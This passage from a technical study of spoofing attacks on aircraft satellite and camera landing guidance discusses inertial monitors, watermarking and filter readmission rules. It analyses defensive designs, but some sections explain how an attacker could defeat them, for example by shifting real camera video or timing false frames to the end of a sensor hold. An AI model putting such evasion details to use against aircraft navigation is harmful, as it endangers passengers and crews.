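| Perfect, without delay | 140 s | About 6 in 1 million |
| Perfect, without delay | Longer | Rises further |
| Tracking error above 4 mm | Any length simulated | Below 1 in 1 billion |

With perfect tracking, the attacker benefits from a longer attack because each step can be smaller. More frequent satellite measurements also increased the risk by giving the spoofer more chances to corrupt the filter. Tanıl and colleagues expect this effect to level off because the filter gives each measurement less weight when measurements arrive more often.

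The 4 mm figure is so small because the receiver tracks the phase of the radio carrier wave. In the simulation, this measurement had 2 mm of rapidly varying noise. Reflections added a larger error of 1 cm, but it changed slowly and so hardly affected the difference between successive measurements. The monitor could therefore detect a few millimetres of random tracking error on every measurement once it had added up enough of them.

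The result depends on the assumption that the tracking error is white noise, with each error independent of the previous one. A spoofer could smooth its tracking data, but Tanıl and colleagues argue that smoothing would add a delay, which could also reveal the attack. They also averaged the risk over only 20 random samples of tracking error, which is few for estimating a probability of 1 in a billion.

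The main simulations also started the test and the attack at the same time. The risk fell when the attack began later. An attack that began before the test might be more dangerous, but the study left that case for later work. Tanıl's thesis, *Detecting GNSS Spoofing Attacks Using INS Coupling*, reports that monitors of this kind could meet the strictest international integrity requirements for a 747 landing. This result also came from statistical analysis rather than flights under attack.

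### Looking for the tracking error itself

In 2024 the Illinois group published a monitor designed to detect tracking error even before the spoofer adds deliberate error. It converts each innovation into a position difference along one direction, divides that difference by its expected standard deviation, and sums the squares of the results. Tracking error leaves the average difference at zero but increases the spread.

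Without an attack, the expected sum after N measurements is N. With an attack it is N(1 + β), where β is the variance added by the tracking error divided by the normal variance. If the errors are independent, the number of measurements needed to detect the attack is roughly

N ≈ 2 [(a + b(1 + β)) / β]²

Here a and b are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the allowed false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities. When the tracking error is small, halving it divides β by four and multiplies the required number of measurements by about 16.

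This calculation sets the length of the monitor's window. A designer assumes a tracking error and chooses the shortest window that meets the missed-detection limit, which was 1 in 10 million in the group's example. A shorter attack could do harm before the window ends, so the design adds a test that compares the filter's position with one carried forward by the IMU alone from the start of the window. The IMU drifts, so the window should be no longer than necessary. A new, overlapping window opens with every satellite measurement, so the result no longer depends on when the attack starts.

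The group simulated an airliner cruising at 40,000 feet. With a tracking error of 10 cm, the monitor almost never missed the attack after a minute, even if each error persisted for about 40 seconds. An inexpensive automotive IMU did nearly as well as an aircraft-grade one because its accelerometer noise was similar over such short periods. However, the window will be too short if the spoofer tracks the aircraft more accurately than the designer assumed.

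### How much motion does a real approach contain?

Lo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Mass Market Accelerometers for GNSS Anti-Spoofing*, measured the motion of a business jet on four approaches. They placed a smartphone on an armrest and compared its vertical acceleration with the acceleration calculated from precise satellite positions. The measurements agreed closely on the first two approaches, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. Shifting the acceleration record by about three seconds removed most of its correlation with the original. The pattern also differed from one approach to the next, so a recording of an earlier approach would not have matched.

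They then simulated three attackers that tried only to match the acceleration. One assumed no vertical acceleration, and the other two repeated the true acceleration after a delay. The table shows how long the more sensitive of two monitors took to raise its first alarm.

| Simulated attacker | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 | Approach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no acceleration | 53 s | 11 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
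| Repeats it 2 s late | 3.4 s | 1 s | 0.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Repeats it 0.5 s late | 32 s | 8 s | 13 s | 3 s |

The simpler monitor never detected the half-second delay. Neither monitor raised an alarm during calm periods, when an attacker can easily guess the aircraft's motion. The first approach began in such a period, and 53 seconds is most of the example aircraft's 82-second approach. The more sensitive monitor also raised a false alarm on the fourth approach after the satellite data dropped out. Lo and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the acceleration accurately and almost immediately could still introduce a slow drift.

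Calm conditions are a more general weakness. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that a deception at sea can look like the effect of slowly changing currents.

An industrial monitor gave much coarser results than the Illinois simulations. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports that the monitor reliably detected sudden false position changes of 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) and false speed changes of 50 m/s. Its success rate for false accelerations was 93%, below the required 99%. The tests simulated straight and level flight with a small, less accurate inertial unit. The monitor used only the coarser satellite distance measurements, without the carrier phase that made millimetre errors detectable in the 747 study.

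### Which false pictures have to reproduce the motion?

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, divides visual spoofing into digital attacks on the image stream and physical attacks such as patches, projections and decoys. For a motion test, what causes the movement in the image matters more than whether the attack is digital or physical.

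| Attack | Source of the movement | Can motion reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or generated video | The attacker | Yes, unless the air is calm or the attacker tracks the aircraft very well |
| Real video with the runway shifted | The real camera | Hardly |
| Screen redrawn as the aircraft approaches | Mostly the real camera | Only close to the runway |
| Marking fixed to the ground | The real camera | No |

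Generated video is the closest equivalent of a counterfeit satellite signal. Suppose it shows the correct rotation a tenth of a second late. In the rough air assumed earlier, where the pitch and yaw rates vary by about 0.5 degrees per second, the delay shifts the runway by about 2.6 pixels. At 2,000 m, about 10% of tests would fail, compared with 0.02% without an attack. At one test per second, the first failure would probably come within a few seconds. In smooth air, the shift would be only 0.26 pixels, and the failure rate would hardly change.

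The autopilot's response would also be visible in the camera image. In the earlier example, an aircraft took 40 seconds to move 30 m sideways towards a false runway. Three seconds into a normal banked turn of that size, its nose would have turned by about 0.18 degrees, which shifts the runway by 10 pixels in the image. Generated video that left out the turn would already be outside the 6.6-pixel gate.

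An attacker inside the camera's data link can more easily alter the real pictures. To make the aircraft appear 30 m to one side at 2,000 m, the attacker's software shifts the runway by 45 pixels. When a gust turns the nose, the real runway and its shifted copy move together. The software needs the distance to calculate the shift, but a 1% error in distance changes it by less than half a pixel. The software also has to tilt the shift when the aircraft rolls, because a horizontal shift would be wrong by about 4 pixels at 5 degrees of roll. The real picture shows the roll, so the attacker doesn't have to predict it.

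Editing takes time, and a system that triggers the camera itself could reject pictures that arrive late. This would limit how long the attacker's software could take, but the edited picture would still contain the correct motion.

A screen on the ground is an intermediate case. Suppose an upright screen shows a false runway that should appear to lie 500 m behind it. As the aircraft moves sideways, the attacker has to redraw the picture to keep the perspective correct. If the attacker fails to correct for 1 m of this movement when the aircraft is 2,000 m away, the error is only 0.3 pixels, because the screen moves through the image as any fixed object would. At 300 m, the same mistake produces an error of about 6 pixels. That is still well inside the example gate, which is 19 to 21 pixels wide at this distance, so the filter would need a more accurate position estimate to detect it.

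### Millimetres and pixels

The 4 mm result does not apply to a camera, because 4 mm at 2,000 m is 0.006 pixels and the camera's noise is about 1 pixel, or 67 cm at the runway. In precision, the camera is closer to the coarse satellite distance measurements than to the carrier phase.

However, a camera is very sensitive to rotation, which a single satellite antenna cannot measure. One pixel in the example camera corresponds to 0.02 degrees at any distance. An attacker who generates video therefore has to know the aircraft's orientation as well as its position, and orientation would be harder to measure from the ground.

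The next table applies the formula for N to one image coordinate at 2,000 m, where the expected spread is 1.6 pixels. It allows 2 false alarms per 10,000 windows and 1 missed detection per 1,000 attacks, and assumes errors in successive frames are independent.

| Attacker's tracking error | Error in the image | Video needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm in position | 0.006 pixels | Centuries |
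| 10 cm in position | 0.15 pixels | About 10 hours |
| 1 m in position | 1.5 pixels | 7 seconds |
| 0.02 degrees in orientation | 1 pixel | 23 seconds |
| 0.05 degrees in orientation | 2.6 pixels | 2 seconds |

The satellite monitor would easily detect an attacker who tracks the aircraft's position to within 10 cm, but detecting the same attacker with the camera would be practically impossible. An orientation error of a twentieth of a degree, however, would reveal the attacker within seconds. Detection would take longer in practice, because camera errors and the attacker's errors both tend to repeat from frame to frame. A designer adapting the satellite monitor to a camera should therefore base the test mainly on rotation.

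### Moving the aircraft on purpose

If calm air gives the attacker too little to copy, the aircraft can add movement of its own. Dynamic watermarking, a form of physical watermarking, adds a small random signal to the controls and checks that the sensors report its effect. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, explain the method with a simple system:

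yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + b (uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

Here y is the quantity being controlled, u is the normal command, e is the secret random signal, w is random disturbance, and a and b describe how the system responds. The detector uses the reported value z in place of y and runs two tests:

- The average of (zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b uₜ − b eₜ)² should equal the variance of w.
- The average of (zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b uₜ)² should equal the variance of w plus b² times the variance of e.

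If an attacker replays a recording made with the same commands but an older secret signal, the recording passes the second test because it contains a signal of the right strength. It fails the first because subtracting the new signal does not remove the old one. Other attacks can pass the first test and fail the second, so the detector needs both.

Watermarking, like the IMU, cannot detect a constant position offset. Let y be the aircraft's sideways position, with a = 1 because the aircraft stays where it is unless something moves it. If the camera always reports a position 30 m too far to the right, the offset cancels in zₜ₊₁ − zₜ and both tests pass. A false runway fixed to the ground produces this error. Shifted real video also passes because it still contains the effect of the secret signal.

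The method could help more if an attacker falsified the IMU as well as the images, as in the drone simulation of Khazraei and colleagues, because the secret command would provide a reference that did not come from a sensor. If the IMU is trustworthy, the command mainly serves to guarantee some movement in calm air.

Near the ground, the movement has to be small. At 2,000 m, changing the height by 1 m would move the runway by only 1.5 pixels in the image, but it would move the point where a 3-degree path meets the runway by 19 m. Pitching the nose by 0.05 degrees would move the image by 2.6 pixels and, if held for a second, change the height by only about 6 cm. That pitch change is far smaller than the one-degree swings that van Es and colleagues recorded in severe turbulence.

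An airliner can't change to a new random pitch angle 30 times a second. With one new angle per second, a test to detect video that lacks these pitch changes would take from about six seconds to nearly a minute, depending on how much the camera's errors repeat. The software that commands the changes would also need the same level of assurance as the autopilot, since a fault could push the nose down close to the ground. The software could switch off in rough air, where the aircraft's natural rotation already moves the image much further.

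Wind also makes detection harder. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017), Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues simulated autonomous vehicles and found that badly designed watermark tests could not tell wind from a sensor attack. Their own tests included a model of the wind and could separate the two.

Experiments have so far used simpler vehicles than an airliner:

- **Small rover:** *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) reports the detection of replay attacks on a one-tenth-scale rover driving at up to 1.8 m/s, with random signals added to its speed and steering.
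- **Helicopter test rig:** Kim, Ko and Kumar (2021), in *Cyber-Security through Dynamic Watermarking for 2-rotor Aerial Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, tested falsified elevation measurements on a two-rotor laboratory rig. It had only three degrees of freedom, so it could not fly freely.
- **Full-size car:** Ko and colleagues added random braking signals to a car travelling at about 10 m/s. A roadside radar could tell it from the car behind, but the purpose was to identify the car rather than detect an attack.

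None of these tests shows how well a watermark would work on a fixed-wing aircraft in gusts, or how pilots and passengers would react to it.

Another proposal avoids moving the aircraft. Airliners broadcast their position to air traffic control and nearby aircraft through a system called ADS-B, and a spoofer can use these reports instead of its own tracker. Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan (2022), in *Detecting GNSS spoofing of ADS-B equipped aircraft using INS*, suggest adding a deliberate offset to each report. If the offset then appears in the aircraft's satellite position, a spoofer is using the reports to create a counterfeit signal.

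The offset must stay within the accuracy required of the reports, which was 92.6 m in the example. The same method could expose generated video based on those reports, since a 10 m sideways offset would move the runway by 15 pixels at 2,000 m. It would not affect an attacker who tracked the aircraft independently of the reports. Kujur and colleagues also do not establish whether a spoofer could hide the offset by adding random offsets of its own.

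## What should the system do after it rejects a camera output?

A single rejected frame needs no further action. The filter ignores it and updates the position estimate from the IMU until the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later. If the rejections continue, the aircraft is coasting, or navigating on inertial measurements alone. The prediction becomes less certain, so the filter widens its gate. A wider gate makes the filter more likely to accept good camera outputs again, but also more likely to accept false ones. The system therefore needs a limit on coasting, a rule for accepting the camera again, and a point at which it abandons the approach.

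In *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues set time limits for camera faults in a simulated car. Their monitor blocks the camera-based position if an image stays frozen for two seconds, and classifies a camera as failed after ten seconds without a response. If it classifies both the cameras and satellite navigation as unreliable, it raises a critical alarm. The example aircraft flies 700 m in ten seconds, so a landing system needs shorter limits near the ground.

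### How long can the aircraft coast?

Drift partly limits how long the system can go without the camera, because it must still be able to recognise a dangerous false runway when the camera returns. With the gate and miss rate used earlier, detecting a runway 22.5 m to one side requires a sideways uncertainty of about 3 m or less. With the better accelerometer and the starting errors assumed earlier, the uncertainty grows to that level after about 30 seconds. With an accelerometer bias of 1 milli-g, it takes about 21 seconds.

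Height sets the other limit. Suppose the crew or autopilot takes two seconds to respond to an alarm, then pulls up with an extra 0.1 g. The aircraft loses about 7 m during the response and another 7 m before it stops descending. The alarm must therefore sound at a height of 29 m or more to keep the aircraft at least 15 m above the ground.

| | Coasting from 2,000 m | Coasting from 300 m |
|---|---|---|
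| Height at the start | 121 m | 32 m |
| Time to the near end of the runway | 29 s | 4.3 s |
| Sideways uncertainty on arrival there | 3 m | 0.7 m |
| Time until drift is too large | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time until a decision height of 60 m | 17 s | Already passed |
| Time until the latest safe alarm | 25 s | 0.7 s |

From 2,000 m away, the aircraft could coast without camera outputs for 17 seconds if the pilots must see the runway by a height of 60 m, or for about 25 seconds if the system may continue lower. Over 25 seconds, an error of 0.1 m/s in vertical speed would make the height wrong by 2.5 m and move the touchdown point by 48 m, so the system would also need an altimeter.

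At 300 m, drift hardly matters, but the system has only about 20 frames to decide whether to land. The decision depends on why it is coasting. If glare has hidden the runway, the estimate may still be good enough to finish the landing. If the camera detects a clear runway somewhere else, either the camera or the estimate is wrong, and a go-around is safer because there is no time to find out which.

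Small drones can rely on inertial navigation for much less time. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to open-source drone software, allows only "a few seconds" before the errors become too large. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) measured a drift of about 0.08 m after four seconds and 0.25–0.30 m after seven. An accelerometer bias of about 1 milli-g would produce the same drift.

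In those drone experiments, the outcome depended less on the drift than on what the camera saw when vision returned. If the drone had waited or moved back towards scenery it had already seen, only 2–8% of the accumulated error remained. An airliner can't wait or reverse, but the mapped corners of the runway can serve the same purpose. *SP-VIO* (2024) warns that after a long outage, the error can be so large that the filter fails to converge even with good images.

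### When the gate rejects the true picture

If false data have already pulled the estimate away from the true position, the gate can reject the true picture when it returns.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this weakness in Baidu's navigation software for self-driving cars, which combines satellite, inertial and laser-scanner (lidar) positions. They added fake satellite positions to recorded sensor data and searched for the most damaging sequence in each ten-second period. In most periods, the position estimate moved by less than 0.5 m because the lidar kept correcting it. In 14% of them, it moved by more than 2 m and the error grew exponentially. The filter then began rejecting the correct lidar positions as outliers.

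This "take-over effect" mostly occurred when both the filter's estimate and the lidar's reading had high uncertainty. Shen and colleagues designed an attack that probes for such moments and then rapidly increases the false offset. With well-chosen settings, the attack moved the estimate far enough within two minutes to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings.

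Coasting puts a landing filter in a similar state. After 17 seconds of coasting from 2,000 m, the example aircraft's sideways uncertainty is about 1.8 m and its gate extends about 7 m. If the next camera output is 7 m off, the filter accepts it and moves the estimate by 6.7 m, because the camera now appears much more precise than the prediction. The gate then shrinks to about 2 m. A correct following frame would lie 6.7 m from the estimate, so the filter would reject it. A 7 m error still leaves the aircraft above the runway, but after a longer coast or with a poorer IMU, the filter would accept a larger error.

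Keeping the gate narrow can instead make the filter reject too much data. In *FusionCore*, Kharwar (2026) compared two navigation filters on twelve recordings from a wheeled robot. One filter assumed a GPS error of 3 m, although real errors were often much larger. On some drives it rejected so much GPS data that the robot's estimated position depended almost entirely on its wheel sensors. Kharwar's own filter relaxed its gate after a GPS outage of 211 seconds and accepted 105 false positions, 720 to 840 m from the robot's true position. Its error rose to about 788 m before it recovered.

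Kharwar proposes rejecting any position reported after an outage if it implies a speed above, for example, 20 m/s, and calculates that the false positions implied about 3,400 m/s. However, 720 m over the 211-second outage is only 3.4 m/s, so a check over the whole outage would have accepted them. A landing system would have the same problem. After 17 seconds of coasting, a false runway 20 m to one side implies a sideways speed of only 1.2 m/s, within the 3-knot limit.

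False satellite signals can cause navigation problems for airliners that outlast the spoofing attack. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) describes about 20 reports from northern Iraq in September 2023. Some aircraft could not navigate independently afterwards and needed directions from air traffic control. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes the group's finding that ground-proximity warnings do not work correctly after spoofing, even when true GPS signals return. These accounts don't establish that a gate rejected the true signals.

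One remedy is to keep a second estimate that the suspect sensor cannot change. Honeywell Aerospace says its hybrid units calculate both a blended GPS-inertial position and a purely inertial one. Spoofing eventually corrupts the blended position but not the inertial one, which only drifts. A landing system could start a similar inertial-only estimate each time before it begins accepting camera data. If this estimate and the blended one later differ by more than drift can explain, the system should suspect the blended estimate as well as the latest image.

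### Qantas Flight 72 and the fixed wait

The system can also fail if it ignores a sensor for a set time and then accepts the next measurement without testing it, because a recurring fault can return just as the wait ends.

This happened on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The cause was a fault in another kind of sensor data, not an attack or a camera error. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains the sequence in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

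The data were values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. Three units supplied the angle, and the flight control computers normally used the average from units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They also rejected any unit whose value stayed too far from the middle one for more than one second. When the hold ended, they used the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

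A brief spike from unit 1 started the hold, and another was present when the hold ended. Neither lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. In the simulation that reproduced the event, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. In response, they moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. The sudden pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

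Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. According to the ATSB's safety-issue notice (2011), the new software adds checks on the consistency of the three values and looks for oscillations in each one. If it finds a problem, it rejects the unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For a landing camera, a 1.2-second wait would cover 36 frames. If an attacker showed a runway 20 m to one side just as the wait ended, and the filter accepted that frame without a test, the estimate would move by 4.4 m at a distance of 2,000 m. The attacker could then trigger another wait and repeat this, while the filter ignored the true frames in between.

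The A330 had a better safeguard near the ground. Below 500 feet, its stall protection acted only if a high angle of attack lasted at least two seconds. The computers rejected a faulty unit after one second, so the spikes that caused the accident could not have triggered the protection there. A camera monitor could likewise require agreement for longer than it needs to identify a persistent fault.

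### Choosing a readmission rule

Drone software often resumes using a sensor after rejecting its outputs. In ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter rejects GPS positions that disagree with its inertial prediction, but if the disagreement lasts about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the GPS position. This is useful when the prediction has drifted. Applied to camera outputs on a runway approach, the same rule would reset the estimate to match a false runway if the camera kept detecting it for seven seconds, or about 490 m of flight.

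*EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a user's post on a forum for PX4, another drone autopilot, describes a gentler method. After repeated rejections, the filter increases the uncertainty of its position and velocity until valid GPS data can pass the gate. It leaves the orientation and sensor biases unchanged, because a full reset in mid-air could cause dangerous jumps. But persistent false data can also pass once the gate is wide enough.

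Restarting from the camera gives even less protection. *VINS-Mono* (2017), a widely used method for combining a camera with an IMU, restarts if it loses too many image features or its estimate jumps. If a landing system did this while a false runway was in view, the position calculated from that runway would become its new starting point.

After ten consecutive rejections, Kharwar's filter shifts the camera-based map to fit the filter's current position. This makes sense when the camera software has started a new map with an arbitrary origin. But a runway has a surveyed position, so shifting its map would hide the disagreement the system needs to investigate.

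Requiring several consistent frames before trusting the camera again is safer. *NIF-VIO* (2026), a method for camera and inertial navigation on moving carriers, first fits velocity and gravity to recent camera poses. A good fit can still be wrong, because the method can mistake the carrier's acceleration for part of gravity. It therefore uses new IMU readings to predict later images and resumes full use of the IMU only after those predictions repeatedly match. A landing system could test a returning camera in the same way, using frames left out of the initial fit.

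One second of agreement would outlast a typical 0.9-second gust and exclude isolated false frames. The system can wait that long at 2,000 m, but at 300 m it has only 0.7 seconds. A false runway fixed to the ground would still agree for as long as it stayed in view, so the test must also keep a firm limit on the distance from the inertial estimate.

An independent position, for example from satellites or an instrument landing system, can correct errors that consistency checks cannot. In simulations of eight drones, *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) used absolute position references to correct a shared false offset in the satellite data. For drones without their own reference, the error fell from about 10.1 m to 0.39 m.

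| Readmission rule | Main advantage | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | Simple, and recovers from a drifted estimate | Any false output present when the wait ends |
| Several consistent frames | Excludes isolated errors | A steady false runway inside the widened gate |
| Restart from the camera | Fast | Any false runway the software detects |
| Restart from an independent position | Can correct a captured estimate | An attack that also falsifies that position |

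The best of these choices is to restart from an independent position and then require the camera outputs to agree for about a second. If no independent position is available, consistent camera frames are a reasonable substitute after a short coast, while the gate is still narrow. After a long coast, or if the estimate itself is in doubt, the system should declare the camera lost.

### Attacks that aim only at rejection

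An attacker who cannot steer the aircraft to a false position may still be able to stop it from landing. A bright light or a pattern that hides the runway could interrupt the camera's output, and obviously false frames could make the monitor reject it. Either method is easier than a dynamically consistent attack because the attacker does not have to produce believable false motion. The aircraft then has to go around, and repeated go-arounds use fuel and may force it to divert.

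Permanent rejection makes such an attack easier. The redesigned A330 software can discard one of three units and continue with the other two, but a landing system with one camera would lose all its visual guidance after a brief attack. Thys and colleagues suggest three optical sensors to cope with equipment failures. However, a lamp or misleading marking near the runway could affect all three at once.

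Alarm settings involve a similar compromise. ArduPilot warns that a sensitive failsafe can trigger during aggressive manoeuvres, while a less sensitive one lets the vehicle fly further off course before triggering. If a landing monitor calls for a go-around only after a sustained run of failures, an attacker has to disrupt many frames to force one.

Alternative guidance would reduce the effect further. Under the current rules that Thys and colleagues describe, an aircraft that loses satellite guidance during a precision approach must fly a missed approach. Their design can fall back on the camera, so an attacker would have to disrupt both systems to force a go-around.

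An attacker could also use forced rejection to get a false position accepted, by blinding the camera until the gate widens and then showing it a false runway. A 30-second limit on coasting would block the false position 20 m to one side, which needs about 50 seconds to pass, provided that a single accepted frame did not reset the timer. After a go-around, the crew should use different guidance or another runway, because a second approach with the same camera would give the attacker another chance.
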